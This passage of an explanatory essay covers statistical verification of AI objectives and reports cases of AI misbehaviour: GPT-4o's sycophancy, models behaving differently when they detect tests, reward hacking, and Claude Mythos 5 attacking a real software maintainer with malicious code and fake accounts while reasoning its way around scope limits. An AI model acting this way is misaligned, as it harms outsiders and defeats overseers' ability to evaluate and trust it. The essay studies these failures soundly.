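Nearly all of the total comes from the audit. If the engineer ran three million clean simulations instead of 299, the first term would fall almost to zero and she could allow the audit nearly the whole 5% chance of error, but the total would still be about 5.8%. Auditing 2,000 passes and finding the same 3% of bad journeys would lower the total to about 3.7%, but she would have to change the car to get it below 3%.

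From the audit, the engineer can also conclude with 95% confidence that at least 1.3% of the passing runs fail the intended objective. Her certificate that the car collides in fewer than 1% of runs may be valid, but she still can't quote 1% as a limit on bad journeys.

If nearly every run passes the written check, she could skip the inequality and ask people to judge 200 runs sampled from the full set. Splitting the problem helps when the written check catches many failures, because people don't have to watch those runs. It also helps with failures such as collisions, which a machine can count over millions of runs but a sample of 200 would probably miss.

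The audit depends on its judges noticing bad journeys. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit on the gap rises from 6.4% to 8%. The engineer could estimate this detection rate by mixing in runs she already knows are bad. But this works only for kinds of failure she has thought of, and the judges can't find harm that a recording doesn't show. Like any other test, the audit also assumes that the policy stays fixed and that future runs resemble the sampled ones.

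### Adding cheap labels

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to judge answers instead. These models make systematic errors. For example, their verdicts can depend on the order in which they see the answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most evaluation pipelines either treat the models' verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. Similarly, in conformal prediction, *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that errors in labels from a classifier can degrade coverage.

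Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use a large number of cheap labels without trusting them. The method needs a small set of runs that have both a cheap label and a trusted one. To estimate a failure rate, it takes the average cheap label over the large set and subtracts the average error of the cheap labels on the small set:

estimate = mean of f over N runs − mean of (f − Y) over n audited runs

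Here f is the label that is easy to obtain and Y is the trusted one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the judge that produces f labels too many cases as failures, the second term subtracts the excess.

Suppose a language model judges the same 200 passes as the people did. It flags all 6 bad journeys and 3 good ones, so it overstates the failure rate by 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points. It then flags 4.8% of 100,000 further passes. The corrected estimate of the failure rate among passes is 4.8% − 1.5%, or 3.3%. The 95% interval is

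estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

which comes to 3.3% plus or minus 1.7 points. The 200 human judgements alone give 3% plus or minus 2.4 points. Without the language model, the engineer would need about 390 human judgements to get an interval as narrow. (With only three disagreements this formula is a rough approximation, and Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that don't depend on it.)

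The gain depends on how often the judge is wrong compared with how often the car fails. If the judge had wrongly flagged eight good journeys instead of three, the interval would have been wider than the one from the human judgements alone. A later version of the method multiplies the judge's labels by an adjustable weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and that with a suitable weight its variance is no higher than without the judge's labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan a study as if predicted labels were as good as trusted ones will collect too few trusted labels.

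The correction removes the difference between the cheap labels and the trusted ones. If the trusted labels come from people applying the collision rule, the method will estimate the collision rate very precisely, but the engineer will learn nothing about how that rule differs from the intended objective.

### Alarms calibrated on what people flag

Danger is sometimes easier to recognise than to define, so *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses no written definition of safety. A person watches videos of a robot, in this case a small drone, and stops any run that starts to look unsafe. The researchers keep the last state of each stopped run. In later use, an alarm goes off when the drone comes within a certain distance of one of these states, and conformal prediction sets that distance. As with the driver warnings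 of Luo and colleagues, the alarm should on average miss at most a chosen fraction of unsafe runs, though with only a few examples it may go off too often.

Mathematically, a run is unsafe if it reaches a certain set of states, and Feldman and colleagues assume that the observer stops every run that does. If the observer misses some, the guarantee covers only the runs that the observer would have stopped. Suppose the alarm misses 5% of those, and the observer never notices 20% of all dangerous runs, such as those where a motor slowly overheats. The alarm could then miss all of that 20% and 5% of the other 80%, which comes to 24% of dangerous runs. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, α is 5% and β is 20%.

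For some purposes this hardly matters. People differ on how fast a drone may fly near them, and the right limit for a given person is roughly the speed at which that person would stop it. Feldman and colleagues say their system "mimics the human's safety preferences", and where safety is a matter of preference, the flags may come closer to the intended objective than any formula would. They are a poorer guide to hidden faults or slow harms.

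### Predicting cost instead of illness

A health-care algorithm in the United States shows that the statistics can look good even when the label is wrong. Hospitals and insurers use such tools to choose which patients with complex health needs get extra help. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that is widely used. Its intended objective was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its written specification was to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

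The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and found that the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both. At the median risk score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only costs would have found little sign of racial bias.

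Obermeyer and colleagues then counted illnesses and found that, at the score that put patients into the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. So "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health", they wrote. If the algorithm had treated equally sick patients equally, the share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

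The cost records may have been perfectly accurate, so the problem wasn't label noise in the usual sense, and a better predictor of cost would not have fixed it. To test the choice of label directly, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk under each.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
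|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three are reasonable predictors by the usual measures, even of the outcomes they were not trained on. The choice of label affected who got help much more than it affected predictive accuracy, and the Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last.

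The error was easy to see for anyone who looked at the diagnoses and laboratory results, which the hospital already had. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the label to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

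### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the health-care case, nobody outside the study seems to have compared the scores with illness. OpenAI, by contrast, had a warning from its own staff when it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

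A fuller post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and released the new version.

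The A/B tests could not have worked as an independent audit, because they relied on users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to please users would do well on such tests. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

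The intended objective was known in this case. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But no launch test checked for sycophancy, so that guidance had no effect on the metrics the company was watching.

The testers' unease was closer to an audit, since they were judging the model by what OpenAI wanted from it. Their warning is easy to overrate in hindsight, because the post-mortem gives no figure for how often testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much weight the warning deserved. Sycophancy became visible once the model was in wide use, and within about two days of the full release, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full return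 to the previous version the next day.

OpenAI then started adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative impressions, even when the A/B tests look good.

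## Why behaviour under test does not settle which objective a system pursues

In every run, an agent starts at the left end of a corridor, walks right and picks up a coin at the other end. Its objective might be "reach the coin" or "go right". Both objectives lead to a step to the right from every square, so each run has the same probability under both, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios from separate runs multiply, so after a million runs the ratio is still 1. Someone who began by thinking the two objectives equally likely should still think so.

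When failures are rare, an engineer can make up for a likelihood ratio close to 1 by collecting more runs. In the corridor the ratio is exactly 1, so no number of runs is enough. Auditing the runs that passed doesn't help either, because judges who know that people want the coin will see the agent collect it every time. The written specification is correct, and the specification gap is zero.

Moving the coin helps distinguish the two objectives. Suppose the coin lies at the left end, the agent starts in the middle, and an agent with either objective goes the wrong way in 5% of runs. A run where the agent walks right, away from the coin, is then 19 times as probable under "go right" (95%) as under "reach the coin" (5%), and two such runs are 361 times as probable.

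The best-known real case is the coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier, which Di Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 from the platform game CoinRun. The agent ran past the moved coin to the end of the level, jumping over the obstacles as skilfully as before. This skill separates goal misgeneralisation from an ordinary breakdown in unfamiliar conditions. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, describes goal misgeneralisation as competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new setting.

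Even when the coin is moved, an observer can't tell whether the agent's objective is to go right or to reach the end wall, because the wall is on the right. A test can distinguish two objectives only if someone has thought of both and can create a situation where they lead to different actions.

### Working back from behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers from an agent's behaviour a reward that would explain it. Usually more than one reward fits. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites Ng and Russell (2000) and several later papers on this point. The simplest example is a constant reward. Every policy earns the same total under it, so every policy is optimal and the reward fits any behaviour.

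A subtler family of alternatives comes from potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Take any reward R₁ and any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and define

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. The new reward can look completely different from the old one. In a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 3, let Φ be ten times the number of the square and let γ be 0.9. The three steps to the right now earn bonuses of 9, 8 and 7, which looks like a reward for going right. But waiting on the last square costs 3 per step. If the agent walks to the end and stays there forever, its discounted bonuses come to

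9 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × 7 − 0.729 × 30 = 0

(The 30 is the discounted total of losing 3 at every step forever.) An agent that never leaves square 0 also collects a total bonus of 0. In general, each step's γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ(s), leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The policy does not affect the starting state, so the shaping shifts every policy's total by the same amount.

Rewards that differ by potential shaping rank all policies in the same order, so it makes no practical difference which of them an agent pursues. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant, or redistributing it among the chance outcomes of an action without changing the average, also preserves this order. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of these three changes.

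Behaviour can in some cases settle the objective in every way that matters for a given environment. Suppose the agent is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward it can expect after that action and β sets how reliably it picks the better option. An observer who knows this, and knows the agent's action probabilities in every state, can recover a reward that ranks policies correctly in that environment.

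The conditions are very demanding, though. "Every state" includes those in which the coin is on the left, and tests cover only a sample of states. The observer also has to know how the agent turns its objective into actions. An agent that always picks the best action according to some reward behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst action according to the same reward with its sign reversed. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer cannot learn both the reward and the decision rule from one set of behaviour, even by preferring the simplest combination of the two.

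Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in the assumed decision rule can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a car can merge or wait, and merging is worth 0.02 more to it than waiting. With β equal to 1, a Boltzmann-rational car merges 50.5% of the time. If a quirk in the real car lowers this figure by one percentage point, an observer who doesn't know about the quirk will infer that the car prefers waiting. A policy trained hard on the inferred reward would then wait every time.

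Their paper is about inferring what people want, and few people choose like noisy optimisers. A neural network need not do so either.

### When behaviour depends on signs of a test

So far the agent has behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, so the tester in the corridor could learn something by moving the coin. But a policy that responds to the test itself could behave well wherever the tester puts the coin and differently once the test is over. Evaluation awareness is the dependence of a system's behaviour on signs that it is being tested. It requires only some feature of the input that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, not deception or self-knowledge.

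In February 2026 Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, published a theorem about such policies. It has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes only a finite set of interaction histories.
- The possible policies include some whose actions depend on a signal correlated with testing.
- Two of these policies act identically in everything the evaluator can observe and differently elsewhere.

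Santos-Grueiro proves in this theorem that no behavioural test of this kind can determine which of the two policies the system has. The proof expresses the probability of an observed history as the probability of the evaluator's inputs multiplied by the probability of the policy's responses, averaged over the possible signals. Both policies give the same responses with the same probabilities, so any given data set has the same probability under both, and the likelihood ratio is 1, as in the corridor.

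Given the third assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately, and the corridor satisfies that assumption even without a test signal. Test signals give us a reason to expect the assumption to hold in practice, because a tester can copy users' tasks very closely and still leave in a small cue, such as the wording of a standard instruction.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge, but in later use they are present only half the time. One policy always avoids the lava. Another avoids it when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Each policy was tested over 100,000 episodes, and the careful policy failed in 0.009% of them and the shortcut policy in 0.008%. In later use, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.381% respectively. Applying the Clopper-Pearson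 method to the shortcut policy's eight test failures gives an upper bound of about 0.014% on its failure rate. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound does not apply to later use because the test episodes and the later ones were not exchangeable.

How much could behaviour change? Santos-Grueiro gives a limit:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the total variation distance between the policy's actions in tests and in use. I is the mutual information between the setting (test or use) and everything the policy observes, which is zero if the observations give no clue to the setting. Suppose that the two settings are equally common and that the only clue lets a policy guess the setting correctly 60% of the time. Then I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.20, so a failure rate of 1% in tests could be as high as 21% in use. If the clue allowed only 51% accuracy, the failure rate in use could be at most 3%, so realistic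 tests are valuable even when they aren't perfect. However, nobody can measure I directly for a large language model, and asking the model to guess the setting gives only a lower limit on the information it has.

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to show that a language model can implement such a policy. Training rewarded one fixed label, meaning "refuse", after an instruction that signalled evaluation, and another, meaning "comply", after an instruction that signalled deployment. On new user prompts, the model gave the intended label 100% of the time. Someone who tested it only with the evaluation instruction would have seen only refusals.

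The demonstration proves that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, because this model was explicitly trained to switch between two behaviours. The switch was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, only 459 of 2,880 outputs (15.9%) had the intended label, and two thirds contained neither label. Of the 1,440 reworded deployment instructions, just one produced "comply". He takes the drop as further evidence that little can be inferred about a policy from its results under a standard test instruction. But a tester who varied the wording would quickly have noticed something odd about this model, though a policy that responded to the instruction's meaning would be harder to catch.

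Developers can try to train the dependence away. In a follow-up, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained models so that simple probes could no longer read the cue from a chosen layer of the network. This reduced cue-dependent flattery, insecure code and data leaks without a measurable loss of usefulness. But in some cases the bad behaviour stopped while probes could still read the cue, and in others it came back as the training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes cue-dependent behaviour harder to sustain but cannot guarantee that it is gone.

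### Measuring whether models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models for the large AI companies. It uses "evaluation awareness" slightly differently, to mean whether a model recognises a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measure this in two ways in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Unprompted recognition is the share of runs in which the model mentions, in its output or written reasoning, that it might be in a test. For prompted recognition, they either show the model two transcripts and ask which is more likely to come from an evaluation, or ask it at the end of a run whether that run was an evaluation.

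Souly and colleagues applied these measures to four models working as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company, and compared the simulated transcripts with records of their own staff's real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This let them separate suspicion caused by the simulated surroundings from suspicion caused by the tasks. When the simulation reproduced ordinary tasks from those records, the best model picked out the simulated transcript only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the surroundings were fairly convincing. When the tasks offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model found the simulated transcripts more test-like than the real ones. Souly and colleagues think it may be partly unavoidable that these tasks seem unrealistic, because companies probably don't yet give models such high-stakes work.

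Models also differed in how often they mentioned tests. With written reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but AISI could not see its reasoning. AISI found no sabotage by any of the models, but adds that its tests could miss a model that commits sabotage only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

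A model may recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have anyway. But there is some evidence that recognising tests affects behaviour. Großmann describes an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on texts about evaluation procedures. Afterwards the models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can inflate safety scores.

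### The attack by Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 UK AISI tested how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The models had open internet access, and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of these among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the worst one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

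In its reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so the attack fits at least two explanations. Perhaps the model avoids harming real people and mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. Or perhaps it tends to finish its task even if that harms real people, and the remarks about personas were excuses.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attack was an honest mistake by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. If the attack came from an honest mistake, it should have become rarer as the evidence grew, but it did not. With about four edits, Mythos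 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay the researchers observed.

An explicit section telling the model not to attack greatly reduced attacks, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The model therefore responded to instructions, unlike a policy of finishing the task at any cost. Järviniemi and colleagues describe its reasoning as motivated. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one that appeared in the answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, though they call their evidence for this cause indirect. They also suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult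 tasks, which would make the case similar to CoinRun.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges of the same kind.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
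| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows are close to a real version of the corridor. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of zero, and a count of attacks cannot tell them apart. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might well attack where attacking is easier. (The reasons come from the models' own written reasoning, which may not be a faithful account of why they acted.)

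Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but their outputs mentioned the possibility of being in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

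If Mythos 5.1 had the same tendency to attack as Mythos 5 and held back only when it recognised a test, it would have to recognise the test in at least about 60% of runs for the attack rate to fall from 60% to 0.3%. That minimum is enough only if it recognises the test in exactly the runs where it would otherwise attack. If recognition is independent of whether it would otherwise attack, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs.

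Anthropic has made a roughly similar measurement in other scenarios. Its investigators use interpretability tools, which read information from a network's internal activity, to judge whether recognition of a test affected something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they judged it had in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. If the 35% carried over to AISI's challenges, recognition could not explain the whole improvement. But it may not carry over, since an obvious opportunity to attack a stranger could look more like a test than most of Anthropic's scenarios do. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often recognition matters but not what it changes. Finding that out would require comparing runs that differ only in the signs of a test.

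### What undecidability rules out

Some writers argue that verifying alignment is impossible for a deeper reason. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, starts from Rice's theorem of 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

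No algorithm can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent is safe. For any program M, we can build an agent that runs M in the background and behaves safely unless M finishes, in which case it does something forbidden. This agent is safe exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could check every agent for safety could therefore decide whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

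The result rules out a checker that works for every program, but it still allows particular programs to be checked. A program that only prints "no", for example, is easy to verify. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can in principle be checked at one moment, although the computation may take far too long to be practical. Großmann makes a similar concession about related results, including a proof by Agarwal (2026) that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for more general architectures. These are worst-case results, and the network an engineer wants to check may be very different from the hardest possible one.

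Statistical verification avoids the problem almost entirely because it never analyses the program. If each run has a time limit, 299 independent clean runs give the same 1% bound on the failure rate for a pocket calculator as for the most general AI system anyone can build. The result is a bound rather than a proof, and it holds only for the distribution the engineer sampled.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about systems that modify themselves is stronger. He proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a certified system will still be safe after its next modification. Statistical methods face the same difficulty because they assume that the system stays fixed. The practical answer is to test again after each change, or to allow only changes that come with a computer-checkable proof of safety. Requiring proofs would mean rejecting some changes that are safe but hard to prove safe.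 He fairly counts such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, but engineers routinely make such sacrifices.

Undecidability also has little to do with the coin example, because even a universal checker would need somebody to write down the property to check, and a person who had only thought about coins on the right might not think to check what happens with coins on the left.

### What evidence can still do

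Often nobody needs to know the objective. If the coin will always be on the right, an agent that goes right is as good as one that pursues the coin, and a bound on how often it misses is enough for the user. Santos-Grueiro agrees that tests can establish such bounds within the conditions they cover. Engineers can widen those conditions by sampling from real use, where there is no test for the system to recognise. Sampling works less well for situations that haven't occurred yet, such as a model's first real opportunity to do something serious without anyone noticing.

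Where the objective matters, testers can look for situations in which the candidate objectives lead to different actions, as AISI did with its edited summaries. The work is slow and depends on imagination, but the likelihood ratios can be very large.

An auditor can also examine a system's training data and internals. In the corridor example, the training data would show that the coin was never on the left, so training could not have distinguished the two objectives. It would not show which one the agent learned. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tried this approach on a language model they had trained to exploit errors in reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included examining the model's internals and searching its training data. The fourth, which could only send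 the model prompts and read its answers, did not. This evidence is limited because it comes from one planted objective in one model, and objectives that arise by accident may be harder to find. People or anomaly detectors must also interpret the internals, and Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody has yet shown how to tell an internal feature that reflects robust alignment from one that works only under test conditions.

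Failing a test supports a firmer conclusion than passing one. A hundred clean runs are compatible with many objectives, but one run in which a model exceeds its authority refutes the claim that it never does so. This holds even if the model suspects it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of AISI's simulated runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet, but its attacks still went beyond its instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment, partly because some models also state that they are in a simulation when they are in real use.

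OpenAI acted on evidence of this sort in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Neither result identifies the model's objective. A system with good aims can also overstep by mistake, and Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes alone. But OpenAI could decide against the release without knowing why the model behaved as it did.

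## When exploiting a flawed reward must change the distribution of behaviour

If a flawed reward is a good guide to the intended objective across ordinary behaviour, a policy that exploits it must spend more time where the reward is a poor guide. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this idea in a theorem that sets a minimum distance between the behaviour of such a policy and that of the base policy.

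The distance is between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it visits over time, with later moments counting for less. For the car on the ramp, it includes the share of time the car spends stopped and the share it spends merging at each speed. A policy's average reward depends only on this distribution, because the average is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by their shares.

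### Splitting the proxy reward

Rewards come in arbitrary units, so the theorem measures both the proxy reward and the true reward in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. (These are standard deviations across single moments of behaviour, not across whole runs.) Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. At any moment,

proxy = r × true + residual

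Suppose r is 0.8, and at some moment the true reward is 1 standard deviation above its average and the proxy is 1.5 standard deviations above its own. The true reward accounts for 0.8 of the 1.5, which leaves a residual of 0.7. Under the base policy, the residual averages zero, is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1 − r², or 0.36.

Averaging over the new policy's occupancy measure instead gives

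proxy gain = r × true gain + average residual

So a policy can raise the proxy by raising the true reward or by seeking out moments with a high residual. Reward hacking relies on the residual, and the theorem limits how far a policy can raise it. Each state and action contributes its residual multiplied by the change in its share of time, μ_new − μ_base. Laidlaw and colleagues write this contribution as

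(residual × √μ_base) × ((μ_new − μ_base) / √μ_base)

and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. The squares of the left-hand factor add up to the variance of the residual, 1 − r². The squares of the right-hand factor add up to the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base

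The average residual is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the average of μ_new/μ_base over everything the new policy does, minus 1, so it is zero when the two policies behave identically. If χ² is 11, the things the new policy does are on average 12 times as common in its behaviour as in the base policy's.

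### A minimum shift for hacking

Suppose the new policy is no better than the base policy, so that the true gain is zero or negative. The bracket in the theorem then can't be positive, which means

χ² ≥ (proxy gain)² / (1 − r²)

With r at 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations, the true reward must have improved if χ² is below 4/0.36, or 11.1, even though nobody has measured that reward. Unlike the collision bound, this guarantee covers the intended objective, because the correlation r links the proxy to the true reward. Guarantees about a stand-in normally lack such a link.

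A larger shift in behaviour does not show that a policy is exploiting the flawed reward. The proxy has a variance of 1, so by Cauchy-Schwarz any policy with a proxy gain of 2 has a χ² of at least 4, however good the policy is.

| Correlation r | Minimum χ² for any policy with a proxy gain of 2 | Minimum χ² if it is no better than the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.3 |
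| 0.8 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 21.1 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 201 |

The better the proxy, the more a policy has to change its behaviour to hack it. At a correlation of 0.8, a χ² between 4 and 11.1 rules out hacking. Above 11.1, the policy may be hacking or excellent, and someone has to examine its behaviour to tell which. At a correlation of 0.3, the range that rules out hacking almost disappears.

The minimum also falls with the square of the proxy gain. For a gain of 0.2 it is only 0.11, so mild exploitation may require very little change in behaviour.

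The bound is also conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. There, an engineer who relied only on the bound would reject a real improvement.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tightens the result. It considers every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy, finds the worst one for a given policy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible in that worst case. This gives

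true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 5, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 1.0, compared with 0.82 from the old one. Both bounds reach zero at a χ² of 11.1, so the minimum is unchanged. More harmful policies must shift the distribution of behaviour further. With the same proxy gain, a policy that lowers the true reward by one standard deviation needs a χ² of at least 22.8.

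### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem compares the new policy only with the base policy. If the base policy already blocks the ramp, a policy close to it probably will too. Laidlaw and colleagues chose base policies that people had some reason to accept. For traffic, they trained a network to imitate the standard formula for human driving. For a simulated pandemic, they mixed hand-written strategies with ones that real governments had followed.

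An engineer also has to know r, the correlation with a reward that nobody has written down. For learned rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 0.8 if the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance. But measuring that error takes trusted labels, which depend on the judges just as the audit of passing runs did. Overestimating r can also lead to a false clearance. An engineer who believes that r is 0.8 will clear a policy with a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 8. If r is really 0.5, the minimum χ² for hacking is 5.3, so the policy may be hacking.

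*Robust Optimization* acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose r. It tries several values for each task and keeps the one whose policy has the best worst-case return, which is 0.3 for the traffic task and 0.9 for the blood glucose task. These values are settings for a training algorithm and don't measure how well the proxy and the true reward actually correlate.

Both rewards also need a finite variance under the base policy, since otherwise a gain in standard deviations has no meaning.

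Finally, the theorem requires that the new policy never do anything that the base policy never does. A single new action puts a zero in the denominator of the sum, so χ² becomes infinite and the theorem no longer limits how much worse the new policy may be. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a policy that improves by doing something new. This is reasonable, because a correlation measured on the base policy's behaviour gives no information about the rewards for other behaviour.

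An infinite divergence can be hard to detect. Suppose that in one run in a thousand, the new policy does something the old one never does. The divergence is then infinite, but the total variation distance between the two distributions of runs may be only 0.001. By the rule of three, an observer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the new behaviour at least once.

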